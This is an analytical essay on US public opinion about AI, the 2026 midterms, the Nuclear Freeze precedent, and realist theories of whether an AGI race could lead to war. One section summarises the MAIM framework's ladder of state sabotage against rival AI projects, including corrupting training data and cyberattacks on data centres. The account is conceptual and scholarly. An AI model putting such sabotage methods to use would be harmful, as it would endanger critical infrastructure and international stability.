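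Intense public worry about AI in the United States makes a deal more likely, but on worse terms for the country. If Beijing knows that Americans would accept a deal that leaves them with no lead at all, it can hold out for that deal. Putnam notes that a small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that could be ratified at home, is therefore useful in bargaining. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal Treaty in the 1970s, its secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result.

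A small win-set also makes promises less reliable. A leader may intend to keep a promise but be blocked by people at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. For example, the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he couldn't keep. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether an American president could get the Senate, the AI companies and his own party to go along with a deal.

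Public opinion can matter even when it doesn't force an unwilling leader to act. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Putnam found that each government contained a faction that already wanted the policy its partners were demanding but was too weak to get it adopted alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and let foreign governments appear to push him into it. Officials in Washington who want limits on AI could use Chinese demands in the same way, and public support would make this easier.

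### What Americans tell pollsters

Campaigners most often quote the finding that 64% of American adults oppose developing "superhuman AI", either altogether or until scientists show that it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports this figure from a survey of 2,000 adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette carried out for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute itself campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said never and 34% who said only after confirmation that humans can control it. The second group might welcome superintelligence as soon as engineers solved the safety problem.

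Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results and the description that respondents read. The description defined superhuman AI much as researchers define superintelligence, and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents also read that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which probably alarmed some people who had never thought about it.

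Only 5% of Americans surveyed wanted companies to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, but about another 11% were content to leave it to normal business processes, and many others had no clear view. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, therefore went too far when he concluded in an institute announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

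Polls by organisations that were not promoting a campaign have since found similar worry. In October 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll in which 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

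Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The pollsters and questions differ, so the true increase may be smaller than 30 points, but concern has probably risen.

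More people want AI development slowed than paused. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI, 30% wanted to pause it until its safety could be assessed, 14% wanted the same pace and 5% wanted it faster, according to an Egyptian news report, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed on 16–18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also preferred slowing development to stopping it.

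In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, 64% backed an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe. (The question about superhuman AI was a separate one that drew the same figure by coincidence.) Respondents judged the pause by itself and could also support heavy regulation. When Quinnipiac made people choose between a pause and a slowdown, most chose the slowdown. A president who negotiated a mutual pause would therefore be asking for more than most worried voters say they want.

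### What happens when the question mentions China

Americans who want AI to slow down often want their country to stay competitive as well:

| Poll | Views on AI itself | Views on rival countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Bryson Gillette, 2025** | 64% would build superhuman AI only once it is shown to be controllable, or never | 59% call competing with other countries a good reason to build it |
| **Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026** | 77% want to pause or slow development | 69% say it is important to keep competing with China |
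| **AP-NORC, October 2026** | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Slightly fewer than half call competing with China highly important |

The trade-off between reducing AI risk and keeping up with other countries is clearest in polls that ask about both. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet the same people were split on whether it would be acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Most respondents in the CBS poll said that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

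In the Quinnipiac poll, by contrast, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead on innovation. "Staying in the lead" sounds like a matter of prestige, while "falling behind" suggests danger, and giving up prestige is easier than risking danger. But the questions differ and come from different pollsters, so comparing them can't show how much mentioning a rival changes people's minds. Measuring that effect requires an experiment in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of the same question.

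None of these figures measures support for a negotiated deal in which China slows down too. People who oppose a slowdown only because they fear falling behind would have no reason to oppose a mutual one, provided they trusted China to keep its word. A verified agreement might therefore be more popular than unilateral restraint, though voters who doubt the verification would see the two as the same.

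Most of the people who would need persuading are Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and in the Politico poll Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but they are far short of the 67 senators needed for a treaty, so Republican voters have a great deal of influence over what the Senate would ratify.

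A president with a reputation as a hawk can win approval for an agreement more easily, because his opponents can't easily accuse him of weakness. This is the point of the saying that only Nixon could go to China. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control, accepts that logic but finds that doves can also get their agreements approved by making deals with other elites. In 2010, for instance, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion for the American nuclear weapons complex while trying to win Republican votes for New START. A president seeking approval for a pause might have to make a similar deal, perhaps by promising more money for military AI that the agreement allowed.

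### Chinese opinion

There is less evidence on Chinese opinion, but it suggests much less worry. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Chinese respondents to such online surveys are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and answers about products are weak evidence of views on superintelligence. Still, these problems can't easily explain such a large gap.

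Chinese citizens have no vote on a treaty. Putnam stresses that ratification needn't be democratic, and gives the example of the Japanese military, which claimed a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, the domestic bargaining over a treaty would be among party leaders, generals and perhaps the heads of AI companies.

### How much do voters care?

Politicians respond to opinions that might lose them an election. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November midterms, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. It was very important to 54% of voters supporting Democratic candidates and 34% of those supporting Republicans.

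AI and data centres came tenth out of 11 issues in a Gallup survey of US voters, ahead of only climate change, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation. Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone between 1 and 19 October, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. The Cato Institute also cites a *New York Times* and Siena poll in which fewer than 1% of respondents named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

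In Ohio, however, 55% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results are compatible, because a voter can have several major concerns but only one that matters most. An issue like this can hurt a candidate whose position on it is unpopular, but few people will change parties over it.

Politicians also have to notice that voters care. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring, only 6% expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

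Much of the anger in 2026 was about local costs. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, and only 8% liked such leaders. *Data centres to deepfakes* (Birnbaum and Allison) reports that voters increasingly blamed AI for electricity bills, which had risen by as much as 267%, and feared for their jobs. In one of Pennsylvania's most competitive districts, the Democrat Paige Cognetti compared data centres to the big companies that had once taken what they wanted from the area and left a mess behind (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). Cheaper electricity or putting the data centre in another district can satisfy a voter who agrees with her, and neither requires an agreement with China.

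### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze movement of the early 1980s is the best-known public campaign for an agreement with a rival superpower. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She asked both sides to stop at once and to verify each other's compliance.

This made the idea popular with people who would never have supported American disarmament. About seven in ten Americans backed a freeze in a *New York Times*/CBS News poll in May 1982, but most of them turned against it if it would leave the Soviet Union stronger. That November, a freeze won in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn.

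Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 as a critic of earlier arms control, and his administration was in no hurry to discuss long-range nuclear weapons with Moscow. In May 1982, as the Freeze campaign grew quickly, he proposed large cuts in these weapons. Talks began in Geneva at the end of June.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped bring the United States into arms talks. Using statistical analysis and case studies of American decisions on such talks, he found that activists could influence these decisions by making a president fear for his popularity, giving members of Congress a reason to demand talks, or strengthening officials who already wanted them. The second happened under Reagan in 1983, when a group of moderates in Congress made their support for the MX, a new long-range missile, depend on a more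 flexible American position in the talks.

Other scholars explain Reagan's turn to arms control differently:

- Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and always intended to get rid of them.
- Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change to the months after a NATO exercise in November 1983, when Reagan learned that Soviet leaders might really have feared an American attack.
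- Reagan's supporters say that he wanted to rebuild American strength first and negotiate afterwards.
- Many historians give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

Fischer's account and the one about Gorbachev can't explain why talks began in 1982, since both depend on later events. Reagan's own beliefs and his wish to rebuild the military first could explain why he eventually negotiated, but not why he began well before the build-up was complete. Knopf's explanation therefore accounts best for the timing of the talks, but it accounts much less well for their results. Reagan's first proposals demanded much deeper cuts in the missiles the Soviet Union relied on most, and the Soviets walked out at the end of 1983. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The first big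 agreement, which eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles on land, came only in 1987, after the movement had faded.

The Freeze thus helped to get an unenthusiastic president to negotiate, but it couldn't make him offer terms the other side would accept. A leader facing similar pressure over AI could also open talks to calm the public, then let them drag on while his country kept racing.

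### Pressure for and against restraint in 2026

Some of the pressure for restraint in 2026 came from inside the AI industry. Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Employees also appealed for restraint in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Expert insiders give worried voters a reason to think their fears are sensible, and they give politicians who support restraint some protection from criticism. But they can't offer a president many votes, and opponents can accuse an executive who asks for limits of trying to hold back his competitors.

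Trump rejected the idea within two days. Axios reported that he thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. His position isn't popular overall, since 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, but his own voters are the most likely to agree with it.

Part of the industry spent heavily to limit regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the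 network's largest donors. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million in 68 races for Congress.

Leading the Future's first advertisements show how useful China was to its campaign. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, didn't mention AI directly but referred to promoting American investment in technology in the race to beat China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This made sense because the network wanted support from people who dislike AI but dislike losing to China more.

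The money achieved little. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in the November general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan adds that most Republicans supported by either network lost, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than candidates' positions on AI.

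Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped fuel Democratic victories. Voters also decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The Cato Institute notes, however, that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules.

### Has the pressure reached the talks with China?

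The ballot measures are the clearest case in which public opposition has changed policy, and they apply only to the United States. If they slow American construction, China gets some of what it would want from a pause without promising anything. An American government that expected this might become keener on a deal that slowed China too, but it would have less to offer. Companies can also build elsewhere. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

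National policy has changed less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards. In late September, Trump and leading technology executives instead agreed on voluntary measures, including independent evaluations, with no new binding federal rules. State legislatures have been more active, introducing more than 1,000 AI bills over their last two sessions. The Cato Institute expects the new Democratic Congress to clash with the White House over broad regulation, but thinks the two might agree on narrower matters such as privacy or children's use of chatbots.

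The evidence that voters pushed Trump towards talks with China is weak. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, when polls showed great concern about AI, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" 17 days after his party had lost both chambers of Congress. He may have wanted to reassure the public, but the timing fits at least as well with a response to the summer's AI accidents or a desire for a success at a summit. An incident channel also loses him almost no support among voters who want the US to stay ahead in AI.

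So far, public worry has produced local restrictions, state bills and voluntary promises from companies. It has made talks with China easier to defend at home, but there is little sign that it caused them. The 2026 votes on AI were about whether data centres could be built near voters' homes, whereas the nuclear Freeze campaign of 1982 put a demand addressed to both superpowers on the ballot in nine states.

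## Why do offensive realists expect war to become more acceptable?

Voters and party colleagues can restrain a leader only if he has a real choice, and offensive realists think great powers have very little choice. In their theory, no authority stands above states, so to survive, each state seeks as much power as it can get. The chance to gain lasting dominance through a technology would then justify risks that no ordinary gain would justify.

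### Five assumptions

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer set out the theory in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He makes five assumptions:

1. The international system is anarchic, meaning that no government above the states protects them from each other.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain that another won't attack it, now or later.
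4. States want above all to survive, which means keeping their territory and running their own affairs.
5. States are rational. They consider how others will react, though they often have to guess.

Offensive realists argue that even states that want only to be left alone have reason to compete for power. Two such states can't be sure of each other's intentions, and no higher authority can protect them, so each is safest when it is much stronger than the other. Neither can tell how much stronger it needs to be, because that depends on the balance of power twenty years from now. A prudent state therefore keeps gathering power until it dominates its region, taking it from rivals when the likely gains outweigh the likely losses.

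Offensive realists leave a country's constitution out of this reasoning. Mearsheimer writes that his theory doesn't depend on whether Bismarck, Kaiser Wilhelm or Hitler led Germany in 1905, or whether Germany was a democracy, but on how much power it had. He accepts that Americans dislike thinking this way, and believes their leaders talk about ideals in public and power in private. If he is right, polls on AI will affect how a president describes his policy more than the policy itself. The Nuclear Freeze is a difficult case for this view, since protest seems to have affected when Reagan opened talks with Moscow.

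### What holds great powers back

Mearsheimer expects states to attack when they think they will gain more than they lose, and otherwise to wait. He thinks conquest benefits the conqueror often enough to be tempting, and cites a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of the 63 wars between 1815 and 1980.

Mearsheimer describes several things that make war less attractive. One is what he calls the stopping power of water. An army that has to land on a hostile coast starts at a terrible disadvantage, which is why the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere but has never tried to conquer Europe or Asia. Nuclear weapons matter even more, because it is extremely dangerous to invade a state that can still destroy your cities after being hit. AI has two serious contenders, and Mearsheimer also considers a world with two great powers more peaceful than one with several, since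 fewer pairs of states could fight and each finds it easier to judge the other's strength.

In the 2014 edition of his book, Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, expected China's rise to cause an intense rivalry with the United States and a real chance of war. Although his theory implies that the United States would fear the growth of its strongest rival, he ruled out a preventive war because China has a nuclear deterrent.

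Mearsheimer also thinks that no state can dominate the whole world unless it has clear nuclear superiority, meaning it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. He considers this unlikely because its rivals would go to great lengths to keep weapons that could survive an attack.

### How AI could remove the obstacles

A decisive strategic advantage would be that exception. Maurizio Tinnirello applied the theory to AI in a 2019 book chapter, "Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System", which treats AI as a possible route to global hegemony. In this view, states compete for AI for the same reason they compete for any other source of power, and a change of government in Washington or Beijing wouldn't stop them. Rendall and colleagues take from him the idea that a state with superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. The winner would become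 an authority above other states, which Mearsheimer's first assumption rules out.

A decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence would be a larger prize than any that great powers have fought over, and it would make defeat permanent. Germany lost the First World War and was a great power again within twenty years, but a country defeated by a rival with superintelligence could not rebuild its army or look for new allies. Oceans would also offer less protection because software crosses them easily, although an occupying army would still need ships.

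War then costs less in comparison with peace. Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose a state cares only about survival, as Mearsheimer assumes, and considers the loss of its independence as bad as nuclear destruction. Call the chance that it loses its independence by falling behind *d*. It could attack its rival's AI project. The attack has a chance *e* of leading to a nuclear war that destroys the attacker, and if that doesn't happen, it has a chance *q* of removing the danger. Attacking is the better choice when:

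> e + (1 − e)(1 − q)d < d

The left side is the chance of destruction or subjugation after an attack, and the right side is the chance of subjugation without one. The table gives the highest risk of nuclear war the state would accept:

| Chance that falling behind ends its independence | Attack works 10% of the time | Attack works 50% of the time | Attack works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
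| **2%** | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| **20%** | 2% | 11% | 18% |
| **60%** | 13% | 43% | 57% |

In an ordinary rivalry, where falling behind is only slightly dangerous, a state with an even chance of success would accept a 1% risk of nuclear war. If it thought superintelligence was 60% likely to end its independence, it would accept a 43% risk.

Most leaders would surely rather live under a rival than die, so these figures are too high. If a leader considers nuclear war five times as bad as losing independence, the 43% falls to about 6%. The 1% also falls, to 0.2%, so he would still accept about thirty times as much risk as in an ordinary rivalry. The argument therefore works even for leaders who dread nuclear war, provided they believe that *d* is large.

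### Threatening an attack to force a negotiation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turns this reasoning into a policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state can't tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the state is in danger whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. They therefore expect the state to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists.

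A state has a ladder of increasingly violent options:

1. Espionage. Its agents read the developers' messages and break into their phones.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
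4. Physical attacks, such as missile strikes, on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which makes sabotage hard to recognise. Burying a data centre deep underground would protect it from missiles but not from hackers or disloyal staff. An underground data centre would also take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could interfere throughout construction.

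Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and no threat of force would make either keep its word. Under MAIM, a government can tell its rival to admit inspectors or risk losing its data centres. The rival has a reason to agree, since inspections could show that most of its data centres run harmless consumer services. They also suggest that both sides agree to build their data centres far from cities and not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. AI systems could eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, which would protect secrets that human inspectors might learn. The two sides might also build a joint off-switch.

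This is the most direct link between offensive realism and negotiation, because the fear that makes an attack acceptable also gives both sides something to bargain over. The link depends on sabotage working well and carrying little risk of escalation (a high *q* and a low *e* in the calculation above).

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments do consider such attacks, citing the United States, which thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the case is better evidence that leaders will discuss a preventive strike than that they will order one.

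### When the laggard attacks

Alex Amadori and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion in a 2025 model of how superpowers might behave as AI advances. They assume that AI takes over most AI research, progress becomes very fast, the resulting systems have great military value, and no international arrangement stops anyone from building them. If an overwhelming advantage is possible, the race then ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, humans lose control of the AI, or a trailing superpower attacks because it expects to be defeated soon.

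The laggard's motive in their scenario is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, in a world where nobody can negotiate.

Amadori and colleagues work out what would follow from their model's assumptions but do not estimate how likely those assumptions are. Their results also depend heavily on the assumption that no agreement is in place. They therefore show why states would want an agreement before the gap widens, not that an AI race is likely to result in war.

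### Defensive realists expect less aggression

Defensive realists accept that states live in anarchy and can't be sure of each other, but they think a sensible state usually stops well short of maximizing its power. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of modern structural realism, argued that other states unite against one that becomes too strong, so seeking dominance tends to make a country less safe. Coalitions formed against both Napoleon and Hitler, for example, and defeated them.

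Robert Jervis explained in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) why even cautious states may frighten each other. The steps that one state takes to protect itself often make others less secure, and they respond in kind. How bad this gets depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
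|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell attack from defence** | Very dangerous, since even peaceful states have reason to strike first | Tense, but states can protect themselves without endangering others much |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but must watch for aggressors | Safest, since states can arm for defence without alarming anyone |

AI belongs in the top row. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A data centre that designs medicines this month could design weapons the next. MAIM makes this worse, because a government that plants malware in its rival's power grid to stop a training run has also prepared for a war.

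It is harder to say whether AI favors attackers or defenders. On the battlefield it may help defenders, since attacking troops have to cross open ground where better sensors and faster targeting can find them. But Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have a strong advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure.

If AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, attack would beat defence completely, and the usual remedy of balancing against the strongest state would come too late. A defensive realist who believed this would be about as worried as Mearsheimer. So the two schools' disagreement about AI is largely over the factual question of whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons.

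### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Fearon, whose 1995 article explained why rational states fight, doubts it. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or by stopping nearly all of them from reaching their targets. He means the argument to cover superintelligence as well.

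To disarm a rival, the attacker must find and destroy submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Nobody can rehearse such an attack or know how likely it is to work. Suppose the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If each strike is independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, it is only about 82%, and one surviving missile can destroy a city.

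A single flaw in the rival's command network might disable all its nuclear weapons at once, which would make this calculation far too reassuring. Fearon replies that a state can disconnect its nuclear forces from outside networks much more strictly than it does now and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. He adds that a cyberattack on the command network would paralyse the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

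He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The other side can use missiles that change course unpredictably or surround them with decoys. It could also attack without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

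Fearon also argues that wealth no longer enables a country to conquer others. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If he is right, the ninefold economic lead that worries Alexander in Plan A would not let America crush China. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent, and a country fighting for its independence cares a great deal.

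Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance, which Fearon thinks very unlikely. "Subnuclear dominance" would leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact but might let a state wreck the rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon or win a war fought with drones. Fearon accepts that AI could decide conventional conflicts, especially over territory that neither side considers vital. A leader might fight for that kind of advantage, but it would not be the permanent victory that makes extreme risks seem worthwhile.

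Rendall and colleagues object that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be confident, but it doesn't make any particular outcome likely. As Fearon notes, if we assume AI can do anything that physics allows, no policy can protect against it, and even the citizens of the country that owns it would have good reason not to want it built.

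His case is weaker on timing. Deploying new submarines and hiding weapons in new places takes years, whereas a very fast intelligence explosion might last months. He says his conclusions don't depend much on when superintelligence arrives, but they do depend on how much warning rival states get. He also admits that trying to restore deterrence could be dangerous, for instance if a state programmed its missiles in advance so that nobody could redirect them after launch.

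A government with superintelligence would probably find it too risky to attack a rival that is a large nuclear power. A 10% chance that the rival's deterrent will fail is far too low for the attacker to rely on, but it is high enough to frighten the rival. By the survival calculation, the rival would accept a 5% risk of nuclear war for an even chance of preventing that failure.

### Would an attack on an AI project work?

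A government that does believe in a decisive advantage still needs an attack that would stop its rival from getting one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of the three restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which a government should attack.

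If these objections reduce the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 10%, a state that sees a 60% danger to its independence will accept a 13% risk of nuclear war instead of 43%. Convincing the same state that the danger is only 2% would lower the risk it accepts to 1%, even if the attack still had a 50% chance of success. The belief in a decisive advantage therefore affects the state's willingness to risk war more than the attack's chance of success does.

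Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that nobody needs to hit hundreds of targets, since ruining one important training run would delay the project. Whether a delay is enough depends on what the saboteur fears. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that China wouldn't be disempowered merely because the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. Disempowerment would depend on the size of the gap in capabilities. A laggard might therefore be satisfied with sabotage that kept the leader from getting far ahead, but it would have to succeed repeatedly, and the leader would learn from each attack what to guard against.

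Small attacks are also hard to deter. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, expects the American and Chinese arsenals to discourage any large attack on AI infrastructure. But some sabotage would be too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, and the victim might not know who did it. Damaging the attacker's AI projects in return would do little to punish a state that was losing the race anyway. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook for the opponent's queen.

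In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show how exposed data centres are, but they give little evidence of whether China or America would dare to hit the other's, because neither host country has nuclear weapons and Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### The leader may be the more likely attacker

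In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to keep a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

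This is the reverse of Amadori and colleagues' scenario, and it resembles an argument by the political scientist Dale Copeland, who found in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the strongest military power usually starts a major war when it fears decline. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might use it to plan an attack or protect itself from retaliation, while the laggard would have to act on a prediction about a system its rival was still building.

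The United States currently leads in AI. If Burdette and Demelash are right, anyone who worries about war should pay as much attention to what the United States would do with a six-month monopoly as to what China would do to prevent one. Such a monopoly would be a hard test of Schweller's claim that democracies don't start preventive wars against strong opponents, because a president with superintelligence might find the usual practical reasons for holding back much weaker.

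*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, lists the four factors in the RAND analysis: how large and fast the shift in power would be, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The risk of war is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that arrive quickly and last, and lower if countries take years to adopt AI in their armies and economies.

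One remedy is to make attacks less useful by spreading AI work across many well-protected sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of planning to win the race or slow it down. This approach contradicts MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable so that each side can stop the other. It would also make a pause harder to verify, because inspectors would have to watch many small sites instead of a few huge ones.

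### Would leaders see the danger in time?

Rendall and colleagues think leaders might risk nuclear war to stop a visible intelligence explosion, just as President Kennedy risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until then, since nobody has seen it. Leaders might also doubt that a cyberattack would stop a rival's project.

The comparison with Cuba has its limits. Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites and knew roughly what the missiles could do. He could also simply demand that the Soviets remove them, and he used a naval blockade instead of the air strike some advisers wanted. Evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably consist of intercepted messages, unusual use of computing power and a few surprising results, and advisers could argue for weeks about what it meant.

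Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already penetrated its computer systems, and both sides could then expect to win. Taiwan makes such a confrontation more likely, because China claims the island, whose factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips. A war over Taiwan could easily spread to data centres, even if neither side had intended to attack them.

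Mueller thinks that what leaders believe about AI matters more for peace than what it can do. Clark concludes from RAND's findings that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Warning them that AI may escape human control has a different effect, because it gives each government a reason to stop its own project too. A campaign for a pause that relies mainly on the threat of Chinese dominance might end up supporting the case for a strike.

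Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in separate chapters, disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps fears a long period of uncertainty in which each side guesses at the other's abilities, and thinks quicker, more open progress would produce shared expectations. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies cut corners and a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel it must strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which both sides have good reason to avoid in a race for decisive advantage.

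### An offensive realist case for peace

One can accept all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions and still doubt that aligned AGI, meaning AGI that does what its owner wants, would greatly raise the odds of war. If great powers already seek as much power as they can get, AGI changes only their opportunities, not their motives. As long as nuclear weapons survive, war between great powers remains a very bad option. Mearsheimer's own reason for ruling out a preventive war against China would still apply.

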